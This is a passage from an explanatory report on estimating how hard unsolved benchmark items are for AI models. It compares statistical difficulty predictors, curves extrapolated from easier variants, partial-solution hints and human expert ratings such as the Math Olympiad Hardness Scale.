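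They also measured what each source of information adds to the rubric grades. On SWE-bench Verified, the problem statement alone gave an AUC of 0.786. Access to the code raised it to 0.797, the tests to 0.833 and the reference solution to 0.845. On GSO, the solution mattered most, raising the AUC from 0.728 to 0.774. On Terminal-Bench, the statement alone gave 0.789 and all the sources together gave 0.799. One reason for the difference may be that the full Terminal-Bench prompt includes the benchmark's own label of easy, medium or hard. If a generator supplies no tests or solution, results will probably be closer to the lower figures.

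### Why a constant prediction can score well

The baseline's AUC of 0.718 on SWE-bench Verified is far above 0.5, although it contains no information about which tasks are hard. Krsteski and Meyer explain why. Suppose agent *a* succeeded on task *t* and agent *a′* failed task *t′*. With abilities θ and predicted difficulties b̂, the predictor orders the two attempts correctly if

θₐ − b̂ₜ > θₐ′ − b̂ₜ′

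If every task has the same predicted difficulty, the difficulties cancel and only θₐ > θₐ′ remains. The AUC is then the probability that the agent that succeeded is stronger than the agent that failed. This probability is usually high because strong agents produce more of the successes.

For example, suppose a strong solver succeeds on 80% of items, a weak one succeeds on 20%, and both attempt every item. A random success comes from the strong solver 80% of the time, and a random failure comes from the weak one 80% of the time. The constant prediction therefore orders a random success and a random failure correctly in 64% of cases. It ties in 32%, when both attempts come from the same solver. With ties counted as half, its AUC is 0.80.

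Krsteski and Meyer found that a constant prediction has an AUC of 0.715 on their own data. Giving every task its benchmark's average difficulty raises the AUC to 0.806, although this can't rank tasks within a benchmark. Shuffling the fitted difficulties among the tasks still gives 0.610. The fitted difficulties, which set the upper bound, reach 0.937. Depending on the baseline, a predictor with an AUC of 0.8 may therefore be useful or may be unable to tell a benchmark's easy tasks from its hard ones.

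Computing the AUC separately for each solver removes the problem, because the solver's ability is then the same in every comparison. When Truong and colleagues tested models one at a time, predicting a model's average score for every question gave an AUC of 0.5, while using the questions' fitted difficulties gave 0.78. A per-solver AUC still can't assess a ranking of the designer's thirty items, because it needs at least one success and no model has solved any of them.

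### Ranking tasks within and across benchmarks

Krsteski and Meyer instead measured how well predictions ranked tasks within their own benchmark. They standardised the difficulties so that every benchmark had the same mean and spread, which keeps differences in difficulty between benchmarks from raising the predictor's score. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty for tasks from benchmarks in the training data and for tasks from a benchmark left out of it.

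| Features | Known benchmarks | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the text | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding of the reasoning | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Token entropy, one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features combined | 0.399 | 0.225 |

The combined set of features includes entropy from five models, measures of how much those models disagree, and details about the benchmark and task structure. Text length predicts difficulty very poorly. The embedding is hardly better on known benchmarks and almost useless on an unseen one. It encodes a model's reasoning about the instructions, and it did worse than the embedding in *Messier*, which encoded the instructions themselves.

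In a separate comparison of regression methods, ridge regression put two tasks from the same benchmark in the right order 68% of the time for known benchmarks and 60% for an unseen one. Its correlation for unseen benchmarks averaged 0.277, with a standard deviation of 0.259 across benchmarks, so its predictions were probably almost useless on some of them. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had the highest correlation on known benchmarks, 0.475, but only 0.130 on unseen ones. A standard random forest also can't rate an item as harder than the hardest one in its training data, because it predicts by averaging the difficulties of similar training items.

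The figure for known benchmarks comes from a different kind of test than the designer needs, even though the designer's thirty items come from the same generator as the 70 solved ones. Krsteski and Meyer chose the test tasks at random, so the training and test groups both included easy and hard tasks, whereas the designer wants to train on the easier items and predict the hardest. A closer check would be to fit the regression on the easiest 50 solved items, predict the order of the other 20, and compare it with the measured order.

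Training on only 70 items could also give much worse results than in these studies. Netík and Martinková fine-tuned a language model to predict the difficulty of reading questions from human exams. The rank correlation with the difficulty labels was 0.54 with 800 training questions, 0.60 with 4,300 and 0.64 with 23,000. Those labels were a language model's estimates, and their correlation with difficulty measured on people was only 0.48. In a shared task with 667 medical exam questions, according to Netík and Martinková, the best team reduced the typical error by only about 4% compared with predicting the average difficulty every time. If the designer has to train on 70 items, a few features chosen in advance are safer than an embedding with thousands of numbers.

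These methods are attractive mainly because they use little compute. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that computing features for 100 agent tasks takes about 4 million tokens, compared with 100 million for ten runs of each task. More runs might not help rank items that every model fails.

### Predictions at the top of the scale

A regression pulls its predictions towards the average, and the effect is largest for the hardest items. Measure difficulty in standard deviations from the mean, and let *r* be the correlation between predicted and true difficulty. To keep the average squared error as small as possible, the regression makes predictions that vary less than the true difficulties, with a standard deviation of *r* instead of 1. For items of true difficulty *z*, the average prediction is

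r × r × z

One factor of *r* comes from the smaller spread of the predictions, and the other from their imperfect agreement with the true values. With a correlation of 0.4, an item whose true difficulty is three standard deviations above the mean has an average predicted difficulty of 0.4 × 0.4 × 3, or about 0.5, standard deviations above the mean.

| Correlation | Average prediction for an item at +3 |
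|---|---|
| 0.225 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 1.08 |
| 0.8 | 1.92 |

Krsteski and Meyer report rank correlations, so the first two rows only approximate what their predictor would do. Direct ratings by language models can have a similar fault. Brant and colleagues cite a study of reading questions in which ratings by GPT-4o and o1 followed measured difficulty but were not extreme enough for the easiest and hardest questions.

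The predictions are still correct on average for items with the same features, so all the items with a prediction of 0.5 have a mean true difficulty of about 0.5. But the designer has selected the items that every solver failed, and these are mostly harder than their features suggest. Stretching all the predictions by the same factor would restore their spread without changing their order or making any of them more accurate.

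It is better to use the prediction as the centre of an item's prior. Suppose true difficulties have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 units, and predicted and true difficulty have a correlation of 0.4. Item 12 has a predicted difficulty of 0.8 and item 57 has one of −0.8, each with a remaining standard deviation of about 1.8 units. If five solvers with abilities from 0 to 2 each fail both items once, the most probable difficulties become 3.0 for item 12 and 2.5 for item 57. A future solver of ability 3 would have a 49% chance of solving item 12 and a 61% chance of solving item 57. The features therefore distinguish two items with the same record of failures, but those failures have reduced the gap from 1.6 units to 0.5, and further failures would reduce it more.

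The training data are also weak at the top of the scale, because the difficulties that Krsteski and Meyer fitted to unsolved tasks depend partly on the prior. Suppose two training tasks have true difficulties of 4 and 10, but the same agents failed both equally often, so the fit puts both at 4.5. The regression then treats whatever distinguishes the two tasks as irrelevant to difficulty, which weakens the weights that the designer needs most. The predictions are also judged against these fitted values, so a predictor that ranked the unsolved tasks perfectly would get no credit for it. Leaving these tasks out, as Truong and colleagues did, avoids invented values but leaves the regression without examples from the top of the scale.

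Unsolved items can be kept without first assigning them difficulty values if the weights and the abilities are fitted together, as in the linear logistic test model. Failures on them then count as evidence for weights that make them hard. Ge and colleagues compared this joint fit with a two-stage fit and found little difference. With rubric grades and embeddings combined, the joint fit reached an AUC of 0.843 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.781 on GSO, compared with 0.841 and 0.787 for the two-stage fit. A difference that affects only the few hardest tasks may barely change an AUC over all tasks, so this result doesn't settle which method is better for unsolved items.

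### Explicit levels of demand

Rubric grades might help estimate the difficulty of items harder than any yet solved, because the grades are defined without reference to solvers. For example, Ge and colleagues' highest level of specialist knowledge covers obscure interfaces and protocols and highly specialised fields, regardless of how many agents have that knowledge. They cite *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) among other methods that estimate difficulty without any results.

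An author can extend such levels beyond present solvers, for example by defining levels 6 and 7 while the best models still fail at level 5. A level describes what an item demands, so an item can have a level before anyone has solved it. The order of the levels doesn't depend on results, because a chain of 40 dependent steps demands more than a chain of 20 even if no solver can manage either. And if higher demands have made items harder at every level that solvers have reached, it is reasonable to expect the same at the next level.

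This argument supports ranking demands by difficulty better than it supports estimating the distances between them. Suppose the solved items at levels 2, 3 and 4 have average difficulties of −1, 1 and 3. A straight line would put level 5 at 5 and level 6 at 7, but results at the lower levels cannot show that the next steps are also two units each. The argument also assumes that these demands are what make items difficult. Truong and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a question may be difficult for a language model because the model's training data contained few similar texts. If so, two items at the same level of reasoning could differ widely in difficulty, and new training data could make one of them easy without changing its level.

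The scales in use also stop too low for the designer's purpose. Most of Ge and colleagues' scales end at 5, and if all thirty unsolved items receive the top grade on every scale, the regression gives them all the same difficulty. Adding levels solves this only if the grader can tell the levels apart in an item it can't solve. A program that sets the number of dependent steps in each item can record that number, whereas a language model that grades the finished text may have to guess it.

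## Difficulty extrapolated from easier variants

A program that sets the number of dependent steps in an item can also write the same item with fewer steps. If solvers sometimes succeed on the shorter versions, the designer can measure how fast the pass rate falls with each added step and extrapolate to the version that every solver failed. This trend is easier to measure than one from a regression across unrelated items, because the variants differ in little besides the number of steps. The designer still has to assume that the trend continues up to the unsolved version.

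There are three ways to make the twelve-disk Tower of Hanoi easier. The generator can write a smaller instance, for example with eight disks. It can ask for less of the solution, such as only the first 100 moves. The designer can also keep the question and supply part of the solution, such as the first 4,000 of the 4,095 moves.

Making a smaller instance is possible only if the item has a size that the generator can change. Most puzzles do, but a question about a single obscure fact doesn't. Weakening the problem works even for an open conjecture, since a mathematician can ask for a special case, but there is seldom a natural measure of how much easier that case is. Supplying part of the solution requires a correct solution, which the generator of an unsolved item may not have.

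### Multiplying the chances of each step

Say that item 12 asks for the result of 50 operations, each applied to the result of the one before. If a solver gets each operation right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, its chance of a correct answer after *n* operations is

P(n) = pⁿ

*When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) derives a curve of this kind, mainly by assuming that accuracy never rises as questions become more complex and that the chance of answering two independent questions correctly is the product of the separate chances. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the same curve for agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), measuring a task's length by the time a person needs for it. On this curve, doubling the length squares the chance of success, so a solver has a half-life, the added length that halves its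 chance. For a solver that gets 90% of steps right, the half-life is about 6.6 steps.

A solver that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of completing 10 steps and about a 0.5% chance of completing 50. If the true rate is 92%, the chance is three times as high at 50 steps and nine times as high at 100. These two rates are hard to distinguish using short variants. If a solver succeeds on 35 of 100 attempts at the ten-step version, its true pass rate could be anywhere from 26% to 45%, which implies a per-step rate of 87.5% to 92.3%. The forecast for 50 steps then ranges from 0.1% to 1.8%, and the forecast for 100 steps from about one in 600,000 to one in 3,000.

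### Three curves through the same data

More attempts would narrow these ranges, but only if the independent-step curve is the right one. The designer could also fit a logistic curve, as in the Rasch model, and assume that difficulty rises by the same amount either with each extra step or with each doubling of the length. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the doubling version for its time horizons and measures length in human working time.

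The table shows a solver whose steps are independent and each 90% reliable, along with both logistic curves drawn through its pass rates at 4 and 10 steps.

| Steps | Independent steps | Logistic, equal difficulty per step | Logistic, equal difficulty per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| 6 | 53% | 56% | 52% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% | 42% |
| 10 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.01% | 5.4% |
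| 100 | 0.003% | 0.0000003% | 2.1% |

Up to ten steps, the logistic curves stay within three percentage points of the true values, a gap smaller than the sampling error from 100 attempts per length. At 50 steps, the two logistic forecasts differ by a factor of almost 500. On the Rasch scale, the independent-step curve puts the 50-step item 5.3 units above the solver, while the logistic curves put it 9.1 and 2.9 units above.

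The choice of curve doesn't affect the order of items within such a family, but it can change the order of unsolved items from different families. Suppose item 57 has 20 steps of another kind, and the same solver gets 80% of those steps right. The independent-step curve gives the solver a 1.2% chance on item 57 and 0.5% on item 12, so item 12 ranks as harder. If the designer instead fits the doubling version of the logistic curve to both families at 4 and 10 steps, the chances are 3.1% and 5.4%, so item 57 ranks as harder.

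A good fit is not enough to choose a curve. *GSM-Infinite* (2025) generates arithmetic word problems with any number of operations. On one set of problems, a logistic-type curve explained more than 98% of the variation in models' accuracy. But most of that variation is the drop from near 100% to near zero. A curve that predicts 0.01% accuracy where the true value is 1% would fit almost as well as one that predicts 1%, although the two values are about 4.6 units apart on the Rasch scale.

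Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, report that the independent-step formula fits poorly on repetitive tasks such as arithmetic and reversing a list. They propose that small errors in how a model attends to its context build up until they cross a threshold. Their curve has two parameters, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which a wrong output can compete with the right one. When *q* is 2, the accuracy for a task of length *c* is

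P(c) = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

Accuracy stays close to 100% for short tasks, but for very long ones, doubling the length divides accuracy by about four, so 1% becomes 0.25%. If errors at each step were independent, it would become 0.01%. Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. This curve fitted many of the results closely, deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one. A close fit to the lengths already measured is weaker evidence for the curve than a correct forecast for longer tasks would be.

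### Where the trend can break

Extending any of these curves relies on several assumptions, each of which has counterexamples: one mechanism governs the whole family, mistakes do not build up in longer items, solvers correct mistakes equally often in long and short items, the answer fits within the output limit, and solvers keep the same method.

In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten attempts at each of several solvable versions. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, yet it reliably solved the version with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, and the solver only has to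 repeat this about 100 times. The three-seat boat allows no such routine. A designer who extrapolated from five pairs to 100 and ignored the boat's size would rate an easy item as very difficult.

Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running total as words were called out. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first word, but its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

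To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the next answers were. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the history contained no errors, so the length of the text mattered too. Models that reason before they answer weren't affected by earlier mistakes. Two solvers may therefore need different curves for the same family.

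Corrections have the opposite effect. If a solver that gets 90% of steps right fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective rate is 99%, and its chance of getting 50 steps right rises from 0.5% to about 60%. If it checks its work only on long items, its results on short ones would not reflect this improvement.

An output limit can make a solver's success rate drop to zero at a particular puzzle size. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) estimates that a model needs about ten tokens to write one Tower of Hanoi move. At that rate, the full list of moves takes about 41,000 tokens for twelve disks and 82,000 for thirteen. A solver limited to 64,000 tokens can write out the twelve-disk solution but not the thirteen-disk one, however reliable its moves are.

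An item that seems unsolvable can become easy with a different method. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, most attempts succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that uses a separate model call for each move and takes votes until one answer is far enough ahead. It completed a task of more than a million steps, about the length of the 20-disk puzzle, without a mistake.

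Voting works because it reduces the error rate of every step. Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time, independently, and all wrong votes agree. If the system waits until one answer is four votes ahead, it needs about four votes per step and picks the wrong answer about once in 100 million steps. It then has about a 99% chance of completing a million steps without an error, while a solver that is right 99% of the time on each step and doesn't vote would have essentially no chance.

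### The dispute over sudden collapse

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) started a public dispute about how success falls as puzzles get larger. Shojaee and colleagues tested models that reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and two other puzzles. A program set the size of each puzzle and checked every move. Each model made 25 attempts per size, with up to 64,000 tokens for Claude and DeepSeek. Accuracy declined gradually at first, then fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that there is a limit to how well such models can reason.

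Lawsen replied that the collapse came from the design of the tests. Some models wrote that they would stop listing moves to keep the answer short, and the grader counted this as failure. River Crossing with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat has no solution, so every model was bound to fail those items. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed those items and the Tower of Hanoi items with more than twelve disks.

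The output limit explains little of the failure at smaller sizes. Models began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which require 127 and 255 moves, while Lawsen estimates the limit at twelve or thirteen disks. He suggests that models stop early by choice, but stopping early would leave the list of moves incomplete rather than cause a wrong move, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40.

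Two other experiments support the same conclusion. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting from the current position, and it still had trouble at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) allowed 30,000 tokens for the same puzzle. No answer was cut off, and the study concludes that token limits weren't the main cause of failure.

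Whether a decline looks sudden depends partly on how the designer measures size, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. In one of Shojaee and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of attempts, but its pass rate collapsed at nine disks. With a constant error rate per move, the nine-disk pass rate would be the square of 18.2%, or about 3%, and there would be a 43% chance that 25 attempts all failed, so this drop is not evidence against the independent-step curve.

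Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are harder to reconcile with a constant error rate. The model was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. Even if "almost perfect" means only 95%, the independent-step curve predicts about 66% for eight disks. Yet the candidate solutions in Claude's reasoning were almost never correct at eight disks or more. Claude also made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks, but after move 100 with ten.

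An error rate from one puzzle doesn't carry over to another, either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models may have seen few examples of River Crossing in training, and they advise against comparing problem sizes between puzzles.

Other families show both gradual and abrupt declines. In *OMEGA* (2025), four leading models of the time attempted 100 mathematics items at each level of complexity, and accuracy fell steadily from near-perfect to zero. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025), Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues generated graph and proof-planning problems of increasing complexity and found that performance dropped abruptly.

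Newer models still fail, but at larger problem sizes. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), all the models solved the first two levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided collapse at Level 4. In the same study's water-jug puzzle, a solver measures out an amount by pouring between containers. Every model was perfect through Level 3, only Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at Level 4, and none solved Level 5. On the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one response, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

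A designer also can't extrapolate from the water-jug results, because the family's levels are too far apart. Three perfect scores followed by a zero don't show how steeply the pass rate falls. To measure that, the generator would have to write puzzles of intermediate size until some solver succeeded only part of the time.

### Checking forecasts on longer variants

A stricter test is to fit a curve to results on short variants and compare its forecast with results on longer ones. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) has data for a simple version of this test. In one task, an agent follows a chain of links, and it can see each link only after inspecting the one before. The independent-step curve predicts that the pass rate for 16 links is the square of the rate for 8.

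| Model | 8 links | Forecast for 16 | Observed for 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 76% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 45% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 45% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 4% | 7% |

The three forecasts that started from high pass rates were all too optimistic. The observed rates are all multiples of 1/15, which suggests only about 15 attempts each, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as Qwen2.5-72B's. Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell over long runs, from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

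Yet of the three curve shapes Mittal compared, the independent-step curve fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, accuracy stayed high up to some length and then dropped sharply. A curve can thus fit the measured lengths better than the alternatives and still give poor forecasts. The models are also several generations old, and models that reason at length may behave differently.

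Results from unrelated tasks can't replace a family of variants in such a test. Ord later concluded from METR's data that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the data do not support this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. For example, suppose a solver gets 99% of steps right on half of all tasks and 80% on the other half. Its average success is 51% at 10 steps and 41% at 20, whereas it would be only 26% (51% squared) at 20 if every task had the same constant error rate. The solver's error rate stays constant within each task, but it seems to become more reliable because almost all the longer tasks it completes are of the easier kind.

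Zhao therefore used repeated runs of the same tasks. If the error rate is constant, a model is as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a task as in one run of a task twice as long. If the error rate rises during a task, the longer task with the same chance of success is less than twice as long. For the five strongest models in METR's earlier data, the results suggest a rising rate, under several assumptions that Zhao could not verify. In the later data, whether the rate appears to rise depends on how METR obtained the human times. A rising rate could mean that mistakes build up, or that human time understates how quickly tasks become harder for models. Zhao concludes that deciding between these explanations requires testing models on the same task at several lengths.

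The designer can produce such data for the families that contain unsolved items. If solvers sometimes succeed at up to 20 steps, the designer can fit each curve to versions with 4 to 10 steps and check its forecast for 20. The designer shouldn't use a curve that fails this check to rate the 50-step item, and even a curve that passes could be wrong at 50 steps, especially if solvers reach an output limit or start using a new method between 20 and 50.

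### Supplying part of the solution

Caldarella and colleagues cut a model's own reasoning short, but this method can't rate an item that the model never solves. If the designer has a correct solution, the model can start from part of it instead. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) gives models this kind of help during training, supplying the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the solution's text. At 100%, the model only has to verify the solution.

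Suppose a solver's pass rate on item 12 is 50% when it is given 80% of the solution, 20% when given 60%, and 6% when given 40%. The log odds fall by about 1.4 each time the designer removes another fifth of the solution, so extending this linear trend gives a pass rate of about 0.4% with no help. The designer could also avoid extrapolation by rating each item by the share of the solution a solver needs to succeed half the time, which is 80% for item 12.

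Both methods assume that the difficulty is spread evenly through the solution. If the key idea is in the first tenth, all three variants reveal it, and their pass rates measure only how well the solver can finish the work. The solver's true chance of success without help could then be far below 0.4%. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) tries to avoid this problem in training by having a stronger model score each step for novelty, difficulty and importance to later steps. Removing the highest-scoring steps would test an item better than removing text by length, but the scores come from a model and could be wrong in the same ways as its difficulty ratings.

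More help doesn't always lead to more success. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave a model increasing amounts of a reasoning trace and found that, for 68% to 75% of problems, success with one amount didn't guarantee success with more. It attributes this to distracting steps and concludes that a few pivotal steps matter more than length. Some of the reversals could be chance, because a solver with a 50% pass rate will often succeed once and then fail with slightly more help. Several attempts at each amount would separate the two explanations.

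A model may also fail to use a solution it is given. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), a version of GPT-2 given the whole solution except the final answer was right only about 40% of the time. Today's models are far more capable, but the designer should still check that a solver nearly always succeeds when given almost the whole solution. Otherwise the pass rates partly measure how well the solver reads solutions.

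With these precautions, hints can make hard items informative. *Graders should cheat* (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn each known solution into three hints that didn't reveal the answer. Adding them one at a time made difficult problems gradually easier and separated weaker models from stronger ones. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of human-written puzzles, includes 40 with hints from their authors. Removing the hints lowered accuracy on these puzzles by 10.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 15.0 for Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the loss was on puzzles with two or more hints, while accuracy on those with a single hint changed by at most 4.8 points. The number of hints is therefore a rough measure of difficulty at best.

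These results come from problems with known answers, many of which models could already solve. Such problems are hard to avoid when the hints come from a model's own solutions. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) samples a frontier model until it has ten correct solutions for each problem in its sets from a mathematics competition and the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, so that model can already solve every problem used. A generator that builds an item from its solution could supply hints for items that no model solves, and a designer could then compare the forecasts with later successes. None of the studies of sizes, steps or hints described here made that comparison, so there is no direct evidence of how accurate extrapolation is for unsolved items.

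## Difficulty as judged by human experts

Some unsolved items have no easier variants and no known solution, but a mathematician can still read them and judge how hard they look. Competition organisers and benchmark designers already collect such judgements, so researchers can compare them with what models later solved. However, people wrote nearly all of these items, and experts know things about them that nobody can know about a newly generated item, such as who set them and how long they have been open.

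### Questions for an expert

The designer could ask a mathematician to place each of the thirty unsolved items in a tier, such as hard or very hard, or to say which of two items is harder. The designer could also ask how long a specialist would need to solve an item, what knowledge or new idea the solution would require, or how much it would matter to mathematics.

One item can require more work than another but less insight. Suppose item 12 asks for a count that takes forty hours of routine casework, and item 57 asks for a construction that takes ten minutes to write down once someone has had an unusual idea. A solver that can run code might finish the casework in seconds, while one that has read widely might already know the idea. If the expert only calls both items very hard, the designer can't tell which kind of solver is likely to solve each one.

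### Importance and difficulty

Epoch AI sorts its collection of unsolved research problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, into four tiers. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, Yang-Hui He (2026) counts how many problems in each tier had been solved by autumn 2026.

| Tier | Epoch AI's description, shortened | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least ten years old, and at least two teams have worked on it | 6 of 22 (27%) |
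| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy to produce work of this calibre regularly | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| Major advance | The typical person in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Breakthrough | The typical mathematician would want to know, even outside their own area | 1 of 3 (33%) |

The upper tiers describe how mathematicians would react to a solution, not how hard it is to find. The share of problems solved was 20% in the lower two tiers together and 22% in the upper two, though it should fall with each higher tier if the tiers measured difficulty. The upper tiers contain too few problems to rule out a real link between tier and difficulty, and people may have spent more effort and computing time on the famous problems. Only five of the ten solutions came from AI alone.

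Difficulty is easy to confuse with significance. Epoch AI defines its tiers of problems by significance, but in its *Editorial Board Commentary*, Dan Romik, one of the collection's three editors, refers to problems with "the highest difficulty classification".

Romik argues mainly that the problems' open status is itself a strong sign of difficulty, but this depends on how hard people have tried to solve them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes several problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős for which GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs in January 2026. Number 397 was later found to be a problem from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test, and number 728 was open but was solved with known methods. Daniel Litt, another of the editors, thinks that some solutions to problems in Epoch AI's collection may be implicit in existing literature. A newly generated item has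 no history of failed human attempts, so its open status reflects only the models' failures.

### The Math Olympiad Hardness Scale

*Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Chen, 2025) gives rules for rating problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and similar contests. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates problems from 0 to 60 in steps of 5. A problem rated 5 is very easy by IMO standards, and a typical medium problem is rated 25. No country's team should get full marks on a problem rated 40. Perhaps fewer than five students in the world would solve one rated 50, and anything rated higher is unsuitable for a timed exam.

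Chen's ratings combine several factors into one number. If a problem is simple only for someone who knows projective geometry, Chen rates it 15, because a lower rating would be unfair to students who don't. Chen also assumes that students don't know specialised theorems that would make a problem trivial. Error-prone details raise the rating, and having several different solutions lowers it. A long solution doesn't make a problem hard, but a very short one tends to make it easier than it looks, because one of the many contestants will stumble on it.

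These rules suit students better than models. The specialised theorem was probably in a model's training data, so the rating would overstate the difficulty for the model. The rule about short solutions may work well for models, because a model that makes a thousand attempts is somewhat like a large group of contestants.

Chen uses contest results to correct first impressions of a problem's difficulty. Chen solved Problem 1 of the 2005 IMO immediately, but rated it 20 after finding that students from leading countries had missed it. Contest results don't determine the rating, however. Chen rated Problems 2 and 3 of the 2017 IMO both 40, although their average scores were 2.304 and 0.042 out of 7. Chen explains that Problem 2 was marked generously and used up the time students needed for Problem 3. Many students who tried Problem 3 by itself solved it, though Chen admits that this evidence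 is anecdotal. The designer has no such results to correct an expert's first impression of the thirty items.

Some of these items are also too hard for the scale. Its highest rating, 60, is for problems that a high-school student could eventually solve, but not during an exam. Chen would call Fermat's Last Theorem impossible to rate rather than give it a 60.

### Raters who have and haven't solved the item

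A second rater's ratings suggest that solving a problem changes how hard it looks. In *FAQs for Subjective Ratings (MOHs)*, Mathandski (2025) reports ratings that averaged 4.5 points below Chen's for problems Mathandski had solved and 6.7 points above for problems Mathandski couldn't solve. The 11.2-point difference is more than two steps on the scale.

This difference may be partly real, since people solve the problems that suit them, and partly hindsight, but figures from one person can't separate the two. Either way, if an expert solves three of the designer's thirty items, they may rate those three two steps below the others for reasons that have little to do with models. If the expert solves none, all the ratings are likely to be too high, but their order could still be right.

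Showing an expert the solution can make an item seem easier than it is. Chen warns that people who study the IMO's candidate problems for days or weeks come to see them as much easier than students will find them. A solution helps an expert count the steps and notice the traps, but it doesn't show the search for the key idea or all the approaches that fail. The designer could ask for one rating before the expert sees the generator's solution and another afterwards, and keep both. A large drop in rated difficulty might mean the item needs a single idea that is hard to find but easy to understand.

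The mathematician who writes a problem always knows the intended solution. For FrontierMath, Besiroglu and colleagues therefore had other mathematicians assess each problem's difficulty rating, correctness and clarity. This can catch a careless rating, but if the reviewer has the author's solution at hand, both may underestimate how hard it is to find.

Chen (2024), in *MOHS was a mistake*, thinks it is difficult for experts to judge a problem without trying it, and olympiad problems take a long time to try. The IMO jury gets a few days to consider more than thirty candidate problems, which Chen believes leads to haphazard decisions. Strong students who casually predict that 75% of contestants solved a problem are often far off. Chen suspects that pride is the main cause, because people don't want to call a problem hard if others found it easy. An expert who rates generated items in private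 would feel less of this pressure.

Comparing items in pairs might cancel some of these biases. If an expert overrates all the items they haven't solved by the same amount, the error disappears when they compare two of those items, but not when they compare one with an item they have solved. In the tests by Xiong and colleagues, model judges usually ranked exam questions better by comparison than by direct rating. Neither Chen nor Epoch AI had human experts compare pairs, so their work can't show whether people would improve as much.

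Comparisons also take longer for people. Comparing all 435 pairs at five minutes each would take an expert 36 hours, on top of the time needed to understand the items. If each item were compared with only six others, the 90 comparisons would take seven and a half hours. A sensible compromise would be for experts to rate all the items first and then compare only those with similar ratings.

### Competition ratings and models' results

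In 2025, Epoch AI compared difficulty ratings with models' success on that year's problems from three contests: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the IMO. It combined Chen's ratings with the 1-to-10 scale in *Competition ratings*, a page on the wiki kept by the community of Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), an education company. According to the wiki, its ratings are approximate and many aren't directly comparable, because contests have different rules. For the AIME, a problem's rating depends only on its position in the exam. Most of the success rates came from MathArena, a project that tests models on competitions.

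| Rating | Problems from 2025 | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | AIME, problems 1 to 13 | Several models above 95% at every rating |
| 6 | AIME, problems 14 and 15 (four in all) | Best model, GPT-5, at 69% |
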